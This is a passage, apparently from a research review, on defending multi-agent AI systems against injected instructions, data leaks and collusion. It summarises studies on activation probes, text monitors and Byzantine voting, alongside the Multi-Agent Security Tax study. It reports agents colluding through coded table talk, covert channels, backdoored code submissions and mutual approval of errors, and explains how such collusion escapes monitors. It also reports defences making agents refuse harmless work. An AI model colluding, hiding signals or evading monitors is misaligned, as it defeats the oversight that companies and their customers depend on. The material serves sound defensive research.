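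The rules are written in a formal logic, so a program can check whether an action satisfies them without relying on a language model. This guarantees that the system enforces the rules as written, but not that the rules are right. If the wholesaler forgot to restrict customer records, Maris would let them through.

Cui and colleagues tested Maris on teams of agents for healthcare, supply chains and travel. Some attacks came from compromised agents or tools that tried to obtain too much data. Attack success fell to 0%, and the checks slowed the systems by 4.87% on average. The researchers also report that the teams completed their tasks at a high rate. These tests cover violations of privacy rules, so the 0% doesn't apply to attacks that falsify totals or stop the agents from working.

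Yang and colleagues note that Maris depends on all relevant traffic passing through its monitors. Rewritten information and covert channels are harder to control. For example, an agent could describe a customer in its own words instead of copying the record.

Another option is to keep the real data away from the agents. Reid and colleagues describe systems in which agents handle only placeholders, and a trusted program inserts the data after checking that the recipient is allowed to have it. The emailer could still address a message to the attacker, but the program would not replace the placeholder with the customer list.

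### Separate memory, tools and connections

Agents do not reliably keep information separate when told to. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models leaked private information about 40% of the time when summarising meetings, even with explicit privacy instructions. They recommend separate working memory for each task and each user, containing only information the agent is authorised to pass on.

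Dividing tools among agents has similar benefits, but the sender of the invoice got around it through delegation. The division helps much less if agents will act on any plausible request from one another.

Shared memory also needs labels that show where its entries came from. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake, but a label could have shown that an agent had created the file without any source.

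Few defences exist against attacks that develop slowly. Chu divided threats into 28 combinations of system component and timescale, and found no published defence for seven of them. Attacks already exist for three of those seven. One of the seven covers attacks that build up over several sessions through outside tools and services.

Restricting the connections between agents limits which ones a harmful message can reach. Yang and colleagues mention ResMAS, which changes the connections before a system starts, and SafeSieve, which gradually removes them. However, Hagag and colleagues found no topology that is a safe default. The wholesaler could filter messages at the orchestrator, but entries in the common file would bypass the filter. Closing a connection also doesn't remove false information that has already passed through it.

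### Human approval

An employee who had to approve any email containing customer records could have stopped the attack at the last step. But the employee would have needed to see the original request and the document that the orchestrator's explanation came from, as well as the explanation itself. If the approval screen had shown only that the supplier needed the list to correct its invoice, the employee would have had about the same information as the emailer.

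Approval works poorly when people have to give it too often. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers come to trust automated systems too much, get tired of making decisions, and start approving requests by reflex. They recommend letting software decide on low-risk, reversible actions and reserving human review for actions that are irreversible or unusual, or that have large effects. At the wholesaler, this might mean reviewing emails with customer data and changes to bank details, but not every letter about a wrong total.

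They also recommend a maximum workload per reviewer. If requests arrive faster than reviewers can examine them, the system should slow down or pause less important agents. To test whether the reviews work, the company can insert requests it knows are harmful and count how many the reviewers reject under their normal workload. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent and undo its work, because rejecting one email does little if the agent can try again.

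### What protection costs in completed work

A defence that makes agents suspicious may also make them refuse legitimate work. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents and sent one of them a message designed to make the team mix explosive chemicals. An attack succeeded if an agent instructed the laboratory's robot to make the mixture. The researchers tested each defence in 180 simulations, 36 on each of five OpenAI models.

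Two of the defences were instructions. Both told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and one also told them to help stop the messages spreading. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, gave agents a false memory of refusing a harmful request. In one version, the agent also remembered warning the others. The researchers then gave agents odd but harmless instructions to check whether they still cooperated.

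| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to beware and act | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Instructions reduced cooperation sharply, but false memories had almost no effect on it, so the results don't support a general rule that security reduces cooperation. The best vaccine cut the number of explosions from 42 to 18 in 180 runs. That was only four fewer than with the stronger instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

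The results also varied widely between models. With the stronger instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o caused no explosions, but it followed only 17% of the harmless requests, down from 92%. GPT-3.5's explosion rate rose from 14% to 28% with the weaker instruction and to 33% with the stronger one, although 36 runs per condition are too few to be sure of the size of the effect.

These models are old, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple attacks and defences. Following odd instructions is also an imperfect measure of useful work, since a careful employee might question some of them too. The vaccines require a company to plant false entries in its agents' memory, so any system that labels entries by origin would need an exception for them.

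The study tested ways of making agents more suspicious. Controls outside the model, such as a block on unlisted tool calls, may have different drawbacks. They don't make the emailer distrust a colleague, but they stop legitimate work that the company forgot to permit. Tests by Patil and by Cui and colleagues suggest that this drawback can be small when the designers know the tasks in advance.

### What official guidance recommends

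The report by Reid and colleagues is the most detailed guidance on these controls. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it on 10 August 2026 without committing the government to any action. It covers situations where one company controls all the agents, where several organisations share rules, and where agents meet on the open internet with no common authority.

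The recommendations for a single company include most of the controls above, plus recording the whole chain of actions and rechecking authority before every privileged action.

A company may wrongly assume it is in this first situation. If a supplier uses its own agent to answer the wholesaler's emails, the wholesaler can't impose any of these controls on that agent.

Reid and colleagues compiled existing research and consulted people in industry, so the list reflects their judgement rather than trials of their own. Much of the evidence they cite shows how failures happen, not how well the recommended controls prevent them. One study they mention found that poor coordination between agents caused about a third of failures in multi-agent systems. That is a good reason to try structured messages, but it doesn't show how many failures they would prevent. Likewise, the 40% privacy leakage shows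 that instructions fail, but it doesn't show whether separate memory would prevent the leaks.

OWASP's guidance has a similar basis. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the Top 10 includes practical mitigations and draws on incidents, review by hundreds of experts and thousands of comments. OWASP's scoring guide also recommends limiting autonomy and tools and increasing human oversight. Expert agreement is a reasonable way to choose precautions before good data exist, but it can't show how many attacks those precautions stop.

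The controls are also at different stages of development. OAuth and systems for managing accounts and permissions are established technology. Maris is part of AG2, an open-source framework. SentinelAgent's central program is a prototype of about 350 lines of code. HDP, AIP and Agentic JWT are proposed protocols, and a company buying a product based on one of them should ask for tests of the product itself.

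### Why containment is not recovery

Suppose the wholesaler discovers the attack, deletes the invoice and shuts down the reader. This might stop the reader from doing more damage, but the invoice's effects could already have spread elsewhere. Yang and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops an attack from spreading, from recovery, which restores the system to a safe state.

| What can remain | What recovery has to do |
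|---|---|
| Summaries, plans and memories influenced by the invoice | Find them, then delete them or rebuild them from genuine records |
| Tokens, passwords and permissions that agents have copied or passed on | Revoke them and interrupt the jobs that use them |
| New agents created by a compromised one | Find them and shut them down |
| Customer data or payments that have left the company | Inform the people affected and try to limit the harm |

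Even containment takes time. In SentinelAgent, revoking a token also revokes all the tokens that agents derived from it. The system checks the token for every high-risk action, so it can block the next one after a revocation. For medium-risk actions, agents check only at intervals. An agent that checks every 10 seconds and acts twice a second could complete up to 20 more actions after the revocation.

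Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an orchestrator should also shut down every agent it created. Agents should have a time limit, so that a forgotten one eventually stops. The company should also cap how many agents can run at once and how many resources they can use.

Finding corrupted information is harder than finding agents. SentinelAgent's tokens show who delegated a task to whom, but one job can influence another without any delegation. If the reader agent saved a false note about a supplier's bank details and another agent later relied on it for a payment, the two jobs would have separate chains of tokens. Patil tested 50 cases in which two chains ran together, and in five of them one chain changed a shared record that the other relied on. To handle those five, SentinelAgent needed an extra mechanism that reported the change and triggered new checks.

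The wholesaler could instead restore a copy of the shared file from before the invoice arrived. Reid and colleagues recommend saving such copies during long tasks. But if the company found the false note after a month, restoring the copy would also erase a month of genuine work, and employees might have to recheck several hundred invoices.

Labels could narrow the search to jobs that had read the note. However, the note can influence an agent that never repeats it, so a cautious investigator would have to suspect everything an agent wrote after reading it. If every agent reads the common file at the start of each job, the investigator would soon have to suspect all the company's recent work. Keeping a separate memory for each task therefore reduces the work of recovery, as well as making attacks harder to spread.

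The company then has to verify that the repair worked. It could run the doctored invoice through an isolated copy of the repaired system and check that no customer data moves. It should also compare the bank details in its files with details that suppliers have confirmed by another route, because a false entry could remain even if the original attack no longer works. The company also needs to address the underlying cause, or the problem may return, as it did when OpenAI's agents replaced their erased message board with a new one.

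Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment. A company will probably have to rehearse its own recovery to find out how long it would take and how much it would miss.

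## Can collusion be detected, and can group decisions survive it?

Even if the wholesale company verified every agent's identity, signed every message and narrowed every permission, the reader and the coder could still approve each other's errors. Both are the agents they claim to be, and the reader is allowed to approve totals and sends its approval in the right form. Yang and colleagues give the example of two compromised agents that coordinate through a message that follows the protocol and looks harmless to the other agents. Authentication gives the company a reliable record of who agreed with whom, but it can't show whether the agents reached their verdicts independently.

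A monitor can look for collusion in four places.

| What the monitor observes | Possible sign of collusion | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Agents discuss a plan or use odd wording | The messages look ordinary |
| The communication graph | An unusual pattern of contacts | The colluders have good reason to talk |
| Outcomes | Worse results than honest cooperation would give | Nobody knows what honest agents would have achieved |
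| The models' internal activity | A resemblance to known colluders | The company has no access to it, or the collusion is of an unfamiliar kind |

### Messages and communication patterns

Reading agents' messages is the easiest way to detect collusion, and it works if the agents discuss their plans openly, as those on OpenAI's message board did. It can fail completely if hidden messages have the same distribution as ordinary ones. It can also raise false alarms, because some agents plan to collude and then don't.

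Graph-based detectors represent the whole conversation as a graph, with agents as points and messages as lines between them, and search for agents or messages that don't fit. G-Safeguard uses a neural network trained on such graphs to pick out agents under attack, then cuts their links. GUARDIAN learns to reconstruct the graph as it changes over time and flags the parts it reconstructs badly as suspicious. Both mainly target injected attacks or errors that spread from agent to agent, so success at those tasks is weak evidence that they would catch two agents covering for each other.

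The graph is most useful when agents have no reason to communicate. OpenAI meant its test agents to work alone, so a single line between two of them would have been a warning. The wholesaler's reader and coder routinely exchange notes, so their graph might look the same whether or not they collude.

The monitor also has to cover enough activity. Yang and colleagues point out that a monitor placed at a single agent may miss behaviour that spans several agents, shared files or a long period. A central monitor covers more, but it collects sensitive information in one place, which the company then has to protect and trust.

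### Outcomes that are worse than they should be

A company can ignore what the agents write and measure what they achieve:

shortfall = result under normal operation − actual result

Nakamura and colleagues call a group of agents collusive if its choices cause a shortfall of at least some chosen size. An auditor can apply this definition without understanding the agents' messages or guessing their intentions, but needs a known score and a fair estimate of the normal result. Colosseum had both because its researchers designed the tasks. Their audits also assume that the auditor already knows which agents might be colluding, which is often what an auditor at a company is trying to find out.

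The wholesaler could have an employee recheck a random sample of approved invoices. Suppose the reader and the coder each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both should miss the same error about 1% of the time, or 2 errors in 200. If the employee finds that both missed 12, the check is failing, but the company can't tell from that number whether the agents are colluding or share a blind spot. It could then stop the two agents from seeing each other's notes. Fewer joint misses would suggest that the notes were part of the problem, though the reader may have been trusting the coder's explanations rather than colluding.

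Auditors who look only for a shortfall in the team's total can also miss collusion that just redistributes gains, as the coalitions with the hospital provisioner redistributed them. Auditors therefore need to check who benefits as well as the total.

### Reading the models' internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers had found that a simple classifier, called a probe, can often detect from these activations whether a model is being deceptive. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to groups of agents.

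The researchers trained their probe on committees of four agents choosing between two options. In one example, a hospital committee decides which of two patients receives a liver. The researchers secretly told two members to favour the patient preferred by the hospital's largest donor, and let them agree on their approach in a private channel. All four then debated in public and voted. A control run used the same committee without colluders. The researchers wrote 50 such scenarios in 17 fields, including law, finance and food safety, and kept the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders clearly coordinated and voted as instructed.

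The probe looks for the direction in activation space that best separates colluders from honest agents. If z is an agent's list of activations and d is that direction, then

suspicion score = z · d

where the dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in d and adds up the results. A higher score means that the agent's internal state looks more like a colluder's.

The researchers then combined information from the four agents in five ways:

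- **Peak Suspicion** takes the highest individual score.
- **Deception Split** subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- **Asymmetry Probe** uses the average score, that same gap, and two measures of how widely the scores are spread.
- **Sorted Concatenation** orders the agents by score and classifies all their activations together.
- **Activation Alignment** ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

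The best way to combine the evidence depends on how often agents collude and how strongly they show it. A monitor should look for the highest peak in the evidence if they collude rarely but show it strongly, and take an average if they collude constantly but show it only slightly. Any two or more of the agents could be the colluders, so a group of n agents contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible sets of colluders, which is 11 sets for four agents and 247 for eight.

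### Transfer to new kinds of collusion

Rose and colleagues tested whether the probe could detect collusion outside committees, applying it without retraining to six other kinds of work: code review, stock recommendations, a software release process, a knowledge base, a research report and a news article. Each had six scenarios, run with and without colluders.

They also tested it on 20 games of blackjack, each played once with colluders and once without. One colluder kept track of the cards and told its partner through ordinary table talk when to bet more. The pair agreed on a new code before each game, so a monitor couldn't learn a fixed list of signals.

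The table shows AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Each range covers the five ways of combining the evidence.

| Model that ran the agents | New committees | Six other kinds of work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
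| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The GPT-OSS figures for other work cover only three of the six kinds, because its agents refused to collude in the rest or failed to do so properly.

Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that the best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00 in blackjack, but the best method differed between models. Activation Alignment scored 0.99 on GPT-OSS and 0.76 on DeepSeek, while Deception Split scored 0.40 on GPT-OSS, which is worse than guessing. A company with only the committee results, where nearly every method looked perfect, couldn't have known which one to choose.

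Results for individual kinds of work are even less stable. With Qwen3-32B, the Asymmetry Probe scored 0.86 on the software release process in the first version of the paper and 0.48 in the current version, which uses different probe settings and stricter rules about which runs to keep. Its score on code review rose from 0.66 to 0.99. Each score is based on at most six colluding runs.

Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight agents, the best method scored only 0.64 on the six kinds of work, although detection in blackjack remained almost perfect. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated lowered the best method's average score from 0.89 to 0.82.

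### Comparison with a monitor that reads the conversation

Rose and colleagues also had language models read the blackjack table talk and flag suspicious games. The results depended on the model and what it had been shown.

| Monitor | What it received besides the conversation | Colluding games flagged, out of 20 | Honest games flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Nothing specific | 1 | 0 |
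| Qwen3-32B | A description of the card-counting threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples of colluding committees | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Nothing specific | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of colluding committees | 11 | 0 |

Oxford Engineering quotes one of the researchers on the run in which Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game. The same model made no mistakes once it had a description and examples of card counting, so the conversations contained enough evidence for a capable reader that knew what to look for. The last row is the fairest comparison because the model, like the probes, had learned only from committees. It caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

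Even this comparison favours the probes, because AUROC measures whether colluding games tend to score higher than honest ones, but a working monitor also needs an alarm threshold set in advance. A threshold that suits committees might be wrong for blackjack.

### Collusion, or an instruction to collude?

The main doubt about the probes is that they may partly detect whether an agent has received a secret instruction to collude. Only the colluding agents had read one, and the researchers took the activations after each agent had processed its own instructions.

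Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this. They varied the names, wording and topics, gave all agents in a run an identical final prompt, and made some honest agents forceful so that the probe wouldn't mistake aggression for collusion. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But neither half had received a secret instruction, so this check can't rule out the problem. The probe's success on blackjack and the other kinds of work can't rule it out either, because the colluders there also had secret instructions.

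The more relevant test used agents that nobody had told to collude. Two agents judged each other's work over ten rounds in an environment designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang, much as the wholesaler's reader judges the coder's. A fault kept them from sending each other enough information for a proper check, yet in 229 of 480 rounds at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion, such as accepting work it couldn't verify. Sorted Concatenation scored 0.73 on these rounds and Activation Alignment 0.64. The three methods based only on suspicion scores did no better than chance.

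This result is ambiguous because the agents may have shown poor judgement without colluding. Another model found that agents gave collusion as a reason in only 2 of the 229 rounds. If most of the others were honest mistakes, the probes would have been correct not to react. There is good evidence that probes can detect agents following an instruction to collude, but little that they can detect collusion that arises without one. Probes might therefore be more useful to a company worried about a vendor's hidden instructions than to one worried about agents gradually starting to collude.

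### Who can use a probe

A monitor needs access to the activations while the agents run. The model's developer has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers are public) on their own computers. If the wholesaler rents its models over the internet, only the provider can apply the probes, and the wholesaler has to rely on what the provider reports. The method compares all the agents, but when their models come from several providers, each provider may see only its own part of the group.

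Probes need little computing power once a company has access to the agents' activations. Rose and colleagues trained and ran their probes on ordinary processors, although they needed graphics cards to generate the activations. Because a probe doesn't require another language model to read every conversation, a company could run one alongside a text monitor.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that 1% of groups collude, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest groups. Among 10,000 groups, it catches 90 of the 100 that collude but also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of alarms that are right is

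90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

So about 85% of the alarms are false, even though the detector sounds accurate. Because honest groups far outnumber colluding ones, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

| Groups that collude | Colluding groups caught | Honest groups flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
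| 1% | 38% | 1% | 28% |

The last row uses Rose and colleagues' best result for Llama 3.1 70B on the six kinds of work, at a threshold that flags 1% of honest runs. A stricter threshold makes each alarm more credible, but this one misses 62 of every 100 colluding groups. The 1% is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 8%.

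At these rates, an alarm is reason to investigate a group, but not to accuse it of collusion. The wholesaler could hold the payment and have an employee compare the invoice with the original order, which does little harm if the agents are honest. In the 1% example, employees would investigate 6 or 7 groups for every one that colluded. If the system automatically shut down every group it flagged, it would mostly stop honest work.

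The absence of an alarm is more informative in this example. Of the 9,415 groups that the detector doesn't flag, only 10 collude, or about 0.1%. But nobody knows what share of real groups collude, so companies can't yet calculate these figures for their own agents. They can still get more out of the detector by using it where collusion is more likely or would do more damage, for example on agents that share a private channel or approve large payments.

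Repeated checks also help. In the same example, a colluding group is 18 times as likely as an honest one to trigger an alarm (90% ÷ 5%). The odds that a group is colluding start at 1 to 99. One alarm raises them to 18 to 99, and a second independent alarm raises them to 324 to 99, a probability of about 77%.

Rose and colleagues describe a way to keep a running score of this kind. The score starts at 1. In this example, each alarm multiplies it by 18, and each check without an alarm multiplies it by 0.105 (10% ÷ 95%). For an honest group the average multiplier is

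0.05 × 18 + 0.95 × 0.105 ≈ 1

so its score has no tendency to grow. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of an honest group's score ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. The company could report collusion at 100, which two alarms in a row would be enough to reach.

The guarantee holds only if an honest group's chance of a false alarm stays at 5% whatever happened before. If a harmless feature of the group's prompts caused the first alarm, it will probably cause the second too. Rose and colleagues have left large-scale tests of the method for later work.

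### Votes with some bad members

If a company can't reliably find colluders, it can try to make group decisions that remain sound when a few members are bad. Computer scientists were studying this problem long before language models existed. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease described it in terms of Byzantine generals, who must agree by messenger on whether to attack even though some of them are traitors. A traitor may send different messages to different generals.

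The classical result is that n members can tolerate f bad ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

Seven members can therefore tolerate two bad ones but not three.

Suppose seven agents vote on a payment and up to two may be bad. Bad agents may stay silent, so an honest agent can't wait for more than five votes before it decides. Any two sets of five votes have at least three agents in common, and at least one of those three is honest. That agent gives every colleague the same vote, so two honest agents can't collect five votes each for opposite decisions.

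With three bad agents, an honest agent can wait for only four votes. Two sets of four may have just one agent in common. If that agent is bad, it could vote to pay in one set and to refuse in the other, and the honest agents could reach different decisions.

Signed messages can relax the limit if every message is certain to arrive within a known time, because an agent that signs two conflicting votes exposes itself. The wholesaler could also let a trusted program collect one vote from each agent and publish the result. No agent could then send different votes to different agents, and in a group of seven, the four honest agents would outvote the three bad ones by simple majority if they all agreed. But the wholesaler would have to trust that program completely.

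### What the bound assumes

The Byzantine bound guarantees that the honest members reach the same decision, but that decision can still be wrong. For example, seven honest agents that all misread the same invoice can agree to pay the wrong amount.

It also assumes that the number of bad members stays within the limit, which is much less likely if the members can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a doctored invoice has a 5% chance of fooling each of seven agents. If they fail independently, the chance that it fools more than two is about 0.4%. If they all run on the same model and always fail together, the chance is 5%, about 13 times as high.

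Bad agents can also exceed the bound if they are free to create more agents. A group of seven can tolerate two bad agents, but if one of those two creates a third, the group has three bad agents among eight and can still tolerate only two. The company therefore has to control who can vote. It could give each accountable owner one vote, however many agents the owner runs, and deny votes to agents that other agents have created.

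The theory also requires honest members to follow the rules whatever the bad members tell them. Language-model agents may not do so, and a bad agent that persuades an honest one in effect gains a second vote. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, several bad agents repeated the same false claim, such as that a colleague was away all week. In most of the communication patterns tested, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, although the group's overall schedule suffered less.

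### Four agents, two of them colluding

Rose and colleagues tested their probes on six kinds of work, which also show how groups of language-model agents cope with bad members. The groups didn't use a Byzantine protocol, and its guarantees wouldn't have covered them anyway, because two of the four agents were colluding and a group of four can tolerate only one bad member.

Honest agents nevertheless often prevented the damage when they could examine the evidence themselves. In code review, two colluders tried to get a security flaw approved, and the honest reviewers almost always found it. In the software release process, one colluder wrote flawed code and another wrote tests that avoided the flaw. The honest reviewer and release manager caught it in about two-thirds of runs. When they missed it, the reviewer had trusted the tests and the release manager had trusted the reviewer.

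Groups did worse when honest members relied on what others told them. In the stock recommendation task, honest analysts often repeated the colluders' arguments in their own reports, and the committee tended to choose the stock the colluders wanted. In the knowledge base, honest editors concentrated on their own topics and skimmed the rest, so a biased entry usually got through.

Each task was run only a few times, and the tasks differed in many ways, so these results don't give reliable rates. But they suggest that two honest agents that each check the original material may protect a company better than a larger group that read each other's conclusions. The wholesaler's reader should therefore compare the coder's totals with the invoices before it sees the coder's explanation.

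### Preventive measures

Running agents on different models reduces errors that come from a shared blind spot. A company can also choose a checker that is less likely to take part in wrongdoing. *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* gave seven models an incentive to submit code with a backdoor for review by other agents. Six of them submitted impaired code in 35% to 76% of attempts, while GPT-5 did so in at most 10%. These models are no longer current, but the gap suggests the choice of model may matter as much as variety. The study compared the models' own behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a mixed team would have stopped the bad code.

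Different models can still collude, as the large and small pricing models did. Using different models also makes it harder to detect collusion from activations. Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, and a method that directly compares agents' activations can't be applied unchanged to models with different internal structures. A company may have to choose between reducing shared errors and making collusion easier to detect.

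Separating roles limits what any pair of colluders can do. If the coder calculates totals, the reader checks them and another agent releases payments, two colluders may not be enough. This can fail, as it did in the software release process, where each later agent accepted the previous agent's verdict and the four roles provided little independent checking. Nakamura and colleagues recommend independent verification for powerful roles, such as the hospital provisioner. The company could also vary which agents work together. If two of its six agents would collude, a randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 15 chance of being those two.

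Removing unnecessary private channels is probably the simplest measure, and some evidence supports it. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing a private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each significantly reduced collusion. A company has to count every place where one agent can write and another can read, since OpenAI's agents used a store of software packages to exchange messages. Rose and colleagues recommend designing systems so that collusion stays detectable, because a company can't assume that a monitor added later will find it.
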